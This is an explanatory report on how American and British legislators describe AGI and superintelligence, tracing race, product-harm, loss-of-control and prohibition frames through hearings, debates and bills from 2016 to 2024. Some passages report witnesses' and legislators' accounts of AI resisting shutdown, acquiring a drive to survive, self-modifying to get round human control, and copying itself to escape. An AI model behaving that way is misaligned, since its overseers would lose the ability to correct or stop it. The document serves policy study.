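# How national legislatures describe artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

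## What does it mean to frame AGI or superintelligence in a legislature?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, which appears in most bills as "artificial superintelligence" (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. National legislators now discuss both in hearings, floor speeches, questions to ministers and bills. The United States Congress and the British Parliament have the fullest records.

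Legislators have changed how they talk about advanced AI in just a few years. At first they focused on national competitiveness and harm to consumers. Many then took up the idea of a race for superintelligence, and by 2026 some were warning that people could lose control of it and proposing to ban it. This change is hard to trace because legislators use the key terms loosely and the same facts about AI fit several quite different descriptions.

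### Two loose terms

Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey included an early definition of AGI in a December 2017 bill, the U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017). The bill describes AGI as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors", so a system that could prove theorems and write software but could not comfort a grieving person would not qualify. Later speakers mostly dropped the emotional criterion, and some added others. In the hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), held by the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi included the ability to act without human intervention.

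The meaning of "superintelligence" varies too. In the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, define it as AI that can work on its own for long stretches towards broad goals, can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across most domains, and could alter itself in ways that get round human control. Most definitions of AGI set the threshold at matching human performance. A system that one legislator calls AGI could therefore be superintelligence under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition if it also met their conditions on autonomy and self-modification.

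A single word in a definition can change which systems a law covers. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, an article based partly on a summary of the bill, uses the same "match or exceed" wording. Later that month, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted a definition that uses only "exceeds" but also includes any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The ban would begin at human level, or AGI, under the first wording. Under the second, it would begin just above human level and also cover systems that met the danger criterion without being generally intelligent.

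Congress has also legislated on AGI without defining it. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), contains the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times, but its definitions clause covers only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

In *AI Systems* (2026), from Hansard, the official report of British parliamentary debates, the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose observed that people use "AGI" to mean "a huge variety of different things". He wanted an internationally accepted definition because he thought regulation would otherwise always lag behind AI capabilities. Baroness Berger asked the government about superintelligence "which can surpass human capabilities" (Hansard, 2026), a phrase that does not specify whose capabilities or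 how many of them.

Lord Tarassenko, a peer who belongs to no party, tried to be more precise. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), he borrowed a scale from Google DeepMind that runs from level 1, the ability of an unskilled human, to level 5, at which AI outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow systems, built for one application, separately from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, therefore already counts as superhuman in its field, while Tarassenko put general AI at level 1. The scale does add precision, but he later spoke of "narrow AGI", which is contradictory because the G stands for "general".

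### What a frame is

The standard account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he wrote that to frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes some combination of a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the "cold war" frame in American news about foreign affairs. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence can present several of these four parts, though many sentences present none, and a frame in a particular text may not include all four.

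The facts a speaker leaves out matter as much as the ones they include. Entman illustrated this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the option with a certain outcome as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described the same option as 400 people dying, 22 percent did.

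Four frames recur in legislatures, and a member could use any of them to turn a neutral sentence about advanced AI into an argument. One such sentence is "Several companies are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks." This sentence and the rewritten versions below are invented.

**The race frame** describes advanced AI as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, that one of them will win. In this frame, the problem is that the United States could lose its lead to China, which is trying to build AI that can outthink Americans. The cause is a rival state helped by American hesitation, including restrictions on American companies. The moral judgement sets freedom against tyranny. The remedies are building faster and export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips to China. John Moolenaar,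 who chaired the June 2025 House hearing, told his colleagues that the country was in "a new Cold War", which is nearly the same frame that Entman used as an example.

**The product-harm frame** describes AI as a product that injures users, workers or creators and needs ordinary regulation. A legislator using this frame might argue, "Companies that cannot stop their chatbots from hurting children now want to sell us something stronger, and they should test it and pay for the damage, like the maker of any other product." In this frame, a careless seller is at fault, and the remedy is the same however intelligent the system is.

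**The loss-of-control frame** describes advanced AI as a system that its makers, whatever their nationality, may be unable to direct or stop. A legislator using this frame might say, "Companies are building machines that they do not know how to switch off, and none should go further until independent inspectors are satisfied that people will stay in charge." In this frame, the danger comes from the makers' ignorance and haste, and it is wrong for them to risk other people's lives.

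In **the prohibition frame**, speakers describe superintelligence as something that a law or treaty should forbid anyone to build. A speaker might say, "No company and no government should build a machine that outthinks humanity, because nobody could take it back." Speakers using this frame usually describe the same problem and cause as those using the loss-of-control frame but propose a different remedy, so a single passage often contains both frames. In an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders asked whether anyone really wanted a superintelligence that could act independently of human control, and his remedy was a ban.

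The frames conflict most sharply over delay. A pause is part of the solution in the loss-of-control frame but adds to the danger in the race frame. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, warned in testimony at the June 2025 hearing that the United States could fail by slowing down until China overtook it. Two members who accept the same forecast about AI can therefore support opposite policies.

A real speech can combine several frames. In his opening statement at that hearing, Krishnamoorthi used three by showing a chatbot encouraging a teenager who wanted to get rid of his parents, then a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, then a clip from *The Matrix* in which humans fight machines that have escaped human control.

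### Where the words are on record

At a congressional hearing, a committee questions outside witnesses. The majority party picks most of them and the minority usually names at least one, so the witness list is evidence of what the committee wanted to hear. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. A hearing's title can also frame the issue in advance. The June 2025 hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", which assumes that U.S. AI must lead.

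A prepared statement in a hearing shows what the speaker decided beforehand to put on record. Questions, especially follow-ups, better show what a member understood and cared to pursue, though aides write many of the first ones. Transcripts can also contain errors that make keyword searches miss relevant passages. In the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, for example, a witness speaks of uncontrollable AI systems that "appear eminent", where he surely meant "imminent".

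A floor speech shows more clearly than a hearing how a member chooses to describe AI, because no witness supplies the vocabulary. But the *Congressional Record* can differ from what was said on the floor, since members of Congress can revise their remarks and insert speeches they never delivered. Hansard's editors stay closer to the spoken words and mainly remove repetitions and obvious slips.

Much of the British discussion has taken place in two short formats in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. In one, the oral question, a member asks a question that ministers have seen in advance, a minister answers, and other members follow up. When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked in January 2026 about plans to regulate superintelligent AI, the follow-up questions recorded in Hansard came from Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and non-party peers. Such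 exchanges are good evidence of the government's position and of how widely a concern is shared across parties, but they are too short to show much of anyone's reasoning.

The other format is the Question for Short Debate, in which several members make brief speeches and a minister replies, without a vote. Lord Tarassenko had four minutes to present his five levels. The official question can leave out the main subject of a speech. Lord Fairfax of Cameron's question for 8 January 2026 was about keeping "advanced AI development" safe and controllable, but he opened by calling the advent of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity (Hansard, 2026). The House of Lords Library had prepared a briefing for peers for that debate, which defined superintelligent AI as a hypothetical system that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. Peers who use similar words in the same debate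 may therefore have read the same briefing.

Bills are the most exact of these records, because a sponsor has to commit to a remedy and usually to a definition. Their wording can still be very broad. Hawley and Blumenthal list seven kinds of behaviour that each count as a "loss-of-control scenario", and one is a system behaving contrary to its instructions, which would cover many everyday chatbot failures. Letters take less work to produce than bills, and they are useful mainly for their addressees and signatures. Krishnamoorthi assigned blame by his choice of addressee when he wrote to Ren Zhengfei, the head of the Chinese technology company Huawei, to demand that he answer for his work with the Chinese military. He announced the letter at the June 2025 hearing, on the day he wrote it.

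### Counting words and coding passages

Researchers look for frames in such records in two main ways. The simpler is to count keywords. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that members of a committee say "superintelligence" 12 times in 30,000 words of hearings in one year and 18 times in 60,000 words the next. The raw count has risen by half. But the committee also talked twice as much, and the rate has fallen:

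- first year: 12 ÷ 30,000 × 10,000 = 4 mentions per 10,000 words
- second year: 18 ÷ 60,000 × 10,000 = 3 mentions per 10,000 words

A headline that the committee was increasingly preoccupied with superintelligence would be right about the count and wrong about the share of attention.

Even a correct rate depends on what the words mean. In American records, "AGI" often stands for "adjusted gross income", a figure on tax returns, so a debate on tax credits can look like a surge of interest in artificial general intelligence. Searching for the full phrase avoids this but misses other mentions, because a member who has said "artificial general intelligence" once will probably use the initials afterwards. It also misses near-synonyms. The minister who answered Lord Hunt moved from "superintelligence" to "advanced transformative AI" to "frontier AI" within a few sentences. In September 2026, Common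 Dreams reported, President Trump announced that American government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. If officials and members follow him, counts of "super intelligence" will jump even if nobody is discussing machines that surpass people.

A keyword does not identify a frame. Mark Beall, a policy advocate who testified in June 2025, described the pursuit of superintelligence as a race, but explained that he meant "humanity against time", the danger being that humans would lose control. A program that treated every use of "race" as a reference to competition with China would misclassify his remark. Entman objected more generally that such tallies give every mention the same weight, although one striking sentence that fits what an audience already believes may matter more than a dozen routine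 ones.

Researchers can instead code passages by theme, marking each relevant passage and assigning it to a category under written rules. One rule might assign a passage to the race frame only if the speaker treats a rival state as the cause of the problem or victory over it as the remedy. Under that rule, this part of Beall's testimony would be coded as loss of control. Leach first tabulated who had testified at her six hearings, then traced the stories participants told about technology and the kinds of regulation those stories supported.

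Counting is best for showing when a word first appeared and how fast it spread, but coding is needed to establish how members used it. Coding also depends more on the researcher's judgement. Leach writes as a critic of industry influence and of "AI hype", and a reader with other sympathies might code some of the same passages differently. The usual safeguard is for two people to code the same text separately and report how often they agree.

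### From words to motives and laws

Neither method can establish what a speaker thinks, because other people may have helped write the words. Members of Congress employ staff who draft speeches and questions, and outside groups help too. In Hansard (2026), Lord Hunt begins a speech about a moratorium on superintelligent AI by thanking ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban, for its support. People who hold a conviction often seek help in expressing it, so this does not make him insincere, but a phrase in his speech may have come from someone else.

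Legislators may also be seeking attention, which is equally hard to rule out. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, when, according to the Los Angeles Times, possible presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans. Conviction is the more likely explanation when a member uses the same description for years, repeats it in unscripted exchanges, or keeps to it against their party's wishes. A single speech is not enough to establish the motive. Whether the speech influenced anyone is a separate question, because, as Entman cautioned, finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience.

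What legislators say about AGI can also differ greatly from what they enact. The proposed Sanders–Casar ban was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. By the end of 2025, Congress had enacted only a much milder measure on AGI. Section 1535 of the defence act requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study AGI, among other advanced AI, and report by January 2027. The section does not limit what companies may build, and its authority expires at the end of 2027.

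## How did legislators describe AI before they spoke of AGI?

American legislators worried about a contest with China over ordinary AI before most of them took any interest in AGI. Their concerns were who would train the engineers, pay for the research and enjoy the economic growth. AGI came up between 2016 and 2022, but members usually treated it as science fiction or a distant prospect, and they seldom connected it with China.

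### The 2016 Senate hearing

On 30 November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing of the Senate Commerce subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". A press release from his office, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI. The claim depends on the word "solely", because six months earlier the Joint Economic Committee had held a hearing published as *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016).

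Most of Cruz's opening statement was optimistic. He talked about self-driving cars, voice assistants and the early prediction of disease, and cited a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035. He then quoted a newspaper report that Chinese internet companies wanted to compete "head-to-head" with American ones in AI, and warned that "ceding leadership" to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and could affect its national security. He gave no evidence about Russia and did not mention general AI.

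In 2026, Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* traced Cruz's description of AI as a race back to this speech. The word "race" does not occur in the text his office published, but the reading is fair because the passage presents foreign governments as the danger and American leadership as the remedy. Roll Call also quotes Cruz warning of "grave implications" for national security where the office's text has only "implications", so he may have added the adjective as he spoke.

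In written testimony, Moore (2016), the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the subcommittee that policy over the next several years would determine whether the United States "wins the race to lead this technological revolution". He described mainly a race for people, with bidding wars for young experts "from Beijing to Boston to Pittsburgh to Paris". He estimated that each computer science graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. He suggested multi-year grants for the top 100 researchers, more graduate fellowships and better computer science teaching in schools, and he wanted the country to keep attracting foreign talent.

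Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was less combative. OpenAI was then a non-profit research company chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Brockman wrote that the United States had a lead in AI but "hardly a monopoly", and pointed out that Chinese teams had won the top categories of an image-recognition competition that year. He advised the country to compete on applications and cooperate on basic research, because open publication had drawn researchers from around the world to America. In this early version of the race frame, the remedies were therefore schools, grants and openness. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) reports that members seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation, which hinted at a later argument.

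Cruz raised general AI as a joke, asking, "In a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", in an exchange reported by Route Fifty (2016). Skynet is the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research lab, replied that current technology was nowhere near capable of this, but he thought it was already worth working out how to stop systems from changing their own programming. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reports that the committee also brought up Musk's remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon". Brockman put general AI "ten to a hundred years away", a range so wide that it gives senators little reason to act soon, and he preferred to concentrate on questions that people could answer now.

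The written testimony treated the subject more seriously than these exchanges did. Brockman wrote that the field was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", meaning systems that could solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. He wanted the government to track their progress. Moore thought that deep learning, a technique in which software builds its own models from very large amounts of data, could take AI beyond single tasks. *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) listed the fear that smart systems might modify themselves among the problems that needed research.

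### AGI and China in the same room

By June 2018, House staff had planned a hearing partly around general AI. The charter, held by the National Security Archive (2018), says the hearing was meant to examine the state of AI and the difference between narrow and general intelligence. The transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), offers evidence of whether members yet thought of AGI as something China might build first. In their opening statements, some members discussed AGI and others discussed China, but none discussed both.

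Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who opened the hearing, defined AGI as "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks" and said it was decades away. She then asked whether "we will lose control over machines of our own creation", the central problem of the loss-of-control frame. But she called the idea farfetched, proposed no remedy, and said her constituents were more concerned about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. A few sentences later she praised AGI's "immense potential" to help with "all of the issues we're dealing with today", so she may have been using the term loosely for AI in general.

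Lamar Smith and Randy Weber, both Texas Republicans, talked about China and did not mention AGI. Weber warned that investments by China and Europe "already threaten U.S. dominance". He later asked the witnesses whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in "a really bad spot" competitively, and all three said yes. Smith quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI "will rule the world". He said that, by some accounts, China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030, while the Pentagon's unclassified investment had been only $600 million in 2016.

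These figures are less alarming than they sound, because China's covers 12 years and the American one covers a single year. Spread evenly from 2018 to 2030, China's $7 billion comes to about $580 million a year, slightly less than the Pentagon alone invested in 2016. The American figure also leaves out private companies and every other federal agency. Smith's sources may have missed much of China's spending, but his figures do not show the United States falling behind China.

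Democrats also worried that the United States would lose its lead in AI. Daniel Lipinski of Illinois wanted a skilled workforce to "solidify U.S. leadership in AI as other countries vie for dominance". Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon said the country risked falling behind without more money for long-term research. Bill Foster, also of Illinois, used the same concern to defend immigration, arguing that "our dominance in AI is due to immigrants".

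Brockman testified again, this time telling members that AGI might arrive sooner than people commonly expected. OpenAI had found that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. He said the usual rate of improvement in computing would have produced a 12-fold increase over the same period, and he expected the growth to last another five years. He did not claim that this would produce AGI, only that "we can't confidently rule it out". He also warned of machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified wrongly. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, thought general AI unlikely for decades, "if at all".

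Lipinski asked the two men to explain why they disagreed, then cut Persons short because time was running out and moved on to jobs. Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, said the issue for her was "more about that general AI", but she asked about ethics and the lack of diversity among the people building AI. Brockman connected AGI with a race when he described OpenAI's commitment to refuse "a race to the bottom on safety in order to reach AGI first". The danger he described was that developers would cut corners, whichever country they worked in.

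### Britain as the ethical leader

The House of Lords had set up its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), gives its remit as the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI, which does not include defence. The committee also wanted its country to lead, but it proposed to do so by putting ethics at the centre of AI's development and use, according to UK Parliament's summary, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). The alternative, in the report's words as quoted by Legal IT Insider's *AI in the UK*, was to "passively accept its consequences". The committee used competitive language but did not treat other countries as enemies. A medium-sized country would gain influence by helping to write the rules, and other countries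 could follow them without losing anything.

The committee proposed five principles as the basis for a cross-industry code: AI should serve the common good; it should be intelligible and fair; it should not weaken people's privacy or data rights; everyone should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside it; and nobody should give it the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. The law firm CMS's *AI in the UK* treats these principles as the core of the report. The committee saw no need for a dedicated AI regulator but cautioned against letting a few technology giants monopolise the field, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

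The fifth principle comes closest to later fears about superintelligence, but it concerns powers that people choose to hand over, as they would with an autonomous weapon, rather than powers that a machine takes for itself. Peers had heard of the second problem. In the Society for Computers and Law's *AI*, a member of the committee cited Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", alongside more optimistic views, as the context for the inquiry. The principles, however, were mostly about data, fairness and education.

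Peers debated the report in November 2018 (Hansard, 2018). A follow-up, *No Room for Complacency*, appeared in December 2020, and peers debated it in May 2022 (Hansard, 2022).

### A commission on national security

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its defence act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. The commission was an independent panel concerned with defence that would advise the President and Congress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and it published its final report in March 2021.

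*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) quotes two of the commission's claims. The commission said that America's technological predominance, on which its economic and military power rested, was "under threat", and that AI was "deepening the threat" from cyber attacks and disinformation campaigns by Russia, China and others. Neither claim depends on AGI, since a program can write propaganda or search for weaknesses in a network without being generally intelligent.

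Later speeches about China resemble the commission's language. The commission probably lent authority to a description that members were already using. Cruz had named China and Russia together in 2016, and Weber had spoken of a threat to American dominance two months before the commission was established by law.

### Was the race language dangerous?

Some researchers objected early on to describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that talk of a race carried risks apart from those of an actual race. It could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They suggested describing AI in ways that would encourage collaboration instead.

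Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a similar chain of causes. Governments that believe they are in an arms race may coordinate less with other countries, neglect safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons, all of which could make war between them more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also quote an objection from the AI Now Institute, a research group, that the urgency of "beating" China usually rests on an assumption that Americans would build better values into their AI. Their argument applies to AI that already exists, but they offer it as a hypothesis and do not show that any government neglected safety because of what its legislators said.

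Competition was only one of the stories told about AI. *Contending Frames* (2021), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University, compared it with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Cruz's 2016 hearing contained versions of all four, including Accenture's growth forecast, a mention of Skynet and a senator's question about displaced workers.

Defenders of the race frame can reply to its critics that the competition was real. China published a national AI plan in 2017, and its researchers were winning international contests before that. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call in 2026 that "the competition itself is real", but he called the race frame incomplete and said that people used it to "unlock" policies that needed judging on their own merits. Calling the competition a race implies a finish line and usually one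 winner. Neither was easy to identify for the AI of 2018, which could improve crop yields in several countries at once.

### What they meant by AI

Members mostly thought of AI as a general economic technology. Cruz compared it to the assembly line and the internet. Smith talked about monitoring soil moisture, and Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, talked about wear on wind turbines. Members also raised its military uses. At the 2018 hearing, Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, asked how AI would affect a planned space corps, and Foster complained that too much of the defence budget went on "fighting the last war".

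Legislators' most persistent domestic worry about AI was jobs. Inverse reported that Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, asked at the 2016 hearing, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" Comstock had co-sponsored a bill to prepare workers for AI. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, feared that machines would take "the dignity of work" from people with fewer skills. Witnesses tended to answer that AI would change jobs more than eliminate them, though Persons admitted that "nobody really knows".

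The next concerns were privacy and bias. Veasey described Americans' right to privacy as "under threat", and Horvitz warned that models used in bail decisions could amplify biases in their data. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told the House hearing that face-recognition software could be more accurate on white men than on other people. Veasey had asked earlier about "doomsday-like" predictions for AI. Li said her own doomsday scenario was waking up in 20 years to find that the people leading and building the technology still lacked diversity.

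## How did the US Senate describe advanced AI in 2023 and 2024?

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law held the first of six hearings on "Oversight of AI". The chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice, produced by software trained on his floor speeches. The three witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing the weaknesses of AI systems.

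In 2023 and 2024, senators usually treated advanced AI as a powerful new product that needed rules. Witnesses introduced most of the discussion of AGI and catastrophe. Some senators took up these subjects but often returned quickly to elections, jobs and the power of large companies.

### The lesson of social media

In May, senators most often compared AI with social media. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records Blumenthal saying that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and "failed to seize that moment". Several colleagues pointed to Section 230, a law that protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who complained three times to a company whose app people were using to bully her child. The child died by suicide, and the mother could not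 sue. Graham asked the witnesses to agree that "we don't want to do that again", and Altman said yes.

Altman did not accept the comparison between AI and social media. He said it was "tempting to use the frame of social media", but that a person using ChatGPT is alone with a tool and can check or change the text before anyone else sees it. His objection had little effect on the senators. The comparison implies that the problem is careless companies and a slow Congress, and that the remedies are lawsuits, labels and disclosure. This product-harm frame leads people to expect the kinds of harm that social media has already done.

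Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said AI might be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He did not choose between them. Graham then shifted the comparison from nuclear weapons to nuclear power plants. He said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license every plant, and he thought AI tools should need a licence too. Altman agreed at once. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, later repeated the point about reactors, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, made a similar one about cars, which several federal agencies regulate.

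### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal also reminded Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

This was an odd reading of a sentence about human survival, but Altman did not correct it. He talked about jobs, which he expected to improve, and called OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, "a tool, not a creature". Marcus objected that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the subcommittee what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He did not describe any of those ways, and nobody asked him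 to. Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley asked whether language models that can predict public opinion might help someone manipulate voters.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to asking about catastrophe when he told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI, deliberately or not, "to kill all of us". He asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Kennedy did not ask about self-copying models. He asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, and then whether Altman made a lot of money.

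AGI came up only briefly. Marcus guessed it might be 50 years away and expected it to replace a large fraction of human jobs. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, questioned the need for licences, Altman replied that they were meant for models approaching AGI, not current ones. Hirono agreed that AGI would bring "major harms" but did not say what they were.

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley listed the risks he had noted: lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He did not list human extinction, but he pressed all three witnesses on an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". Altman preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal warned that "the world won't wait", and Booker said that nobody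 would pause.

### Six mentions of China

The word "China", meaning the country, occurs six times in a hearing that lasted almost three hours. Graham used it twice, and Hawley, Blumenthal, Altman and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons used it once each. (An automated search would also find two china shops, one containing bulls and the other a bomb.)

Senators mentioned China for different reasons. Graham worried that international rules would fail if they left China out. Coons said the Chinese wanted their AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthened democracy. Altman came closest to describing AI development as a race when Welch asked about the dangers of creating a regulator. He said one danger was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Senators worried at least as openly about falling behind Europe,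 where legislators were already working on an AI law. Blumenthal said of regulation, "We need to be in the lead".

Six mentions of China are weak evidence that senators were unconcerned about it, because a subcommittee responsible for privacy and law was likely to say less about China than one responsible for defence. Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, told the hearing that classified briefings on AI "have abounded" in that committee. He called the threats from adversaries "very real and urgent" but put off discussing them.

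### July 2023

The second hearing took place ten weeks later, on 25 July. Its transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists five senators, down from thirteen at the first hearing. The witnesses said much more about catastrophe than those at the first hearing. They were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

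Blumenthal's language had shifted to the loss-of-control frame before any of the witnesses spoke. He said that "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" had gripped the public, and that the witnesses' written testimony reinforced such fears. He wanted a new regulatory agency to pay for research into countermeasures, for example against an AI that resisted being turned off. He was still concerned about jobs, and said that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

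Amodei sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as present problems, and systems that might threaten humanity by acting on their own as a long way off. He spent most of his time on a medium-term risk, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had studied this risk with biosecurity experts for six months. Some steps in making such a weapon require expertise that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, which protects the public. Anthropic found that existing models could supply part of that knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk of models supplying all of it within two to three years. The findings were the company's account of its own research, and the forecast assumed that progress would continue at the same pace.

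He also argued that if the United States controlled the supply of chips and the equipment for making them, it could impose strict tests on its own companies "without ceding our national lead to adversaries". In his argument, competition with China was a reason to restrict exports and did not rule out regulation at home.

Bengio said he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be "within a few years or decades". He asked for licences, far more safety research, and work on defences against "rogue AIs", because no regulation would be perfect. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes his written testimony, in which he explained how control might fail. If developers give a system a goal that includes keeping itself running, he wrote, the system has something equivalent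 to a drive to survive. If it is powerful enough and finds a loophole in its instructions, the people in charge may get only a few chances to correct the mistake.

Russell defined AGI for the senators as machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". He thought that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were only part of what AGI would require. His main subject was the "King Midas problem", in which a machine pursues the objective people gave it, but that objective is wrong. His example was social media software that companies had trained to maximise clicks, which learned to do so by manipulating users. He said the problem was greater with language models because nobody knows what objectives they have absorbed from imitating people. He wanted a compulsory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

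Russell also recalled the mathematician Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control. He compared the warning to an email from approaching aliens, to which humanity had sent an out-of-office reply. Blumenthal said it was time to "answer that email". He then asked all three witnesses about threats to the 2024 election, explaining that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election. Hawley began by asking how much of Anthropic Google owned. In his opening statement, he had described his nightmare as a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI.

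Accounts published after the hearing emphasised different points. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, highlights his questions about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and the movement of AI jobs abroad. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, puts his call to control AI directly under the headline. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the "substantive discussion of existential risks from AI" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023).

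### The closed forums and the roadmap

Senators also discussed AI in private at the AI Insight Forums, closed sessions hosted by the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, where they heard from invited guests. The first took place on 13 September 2023, the day after the subcommittee's third public hearing, according to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*. Researchers cannot count and code what senators said in these sessions as they can with public hearings, so there is a gap in the record of how the Senate learned to talk about AGI.

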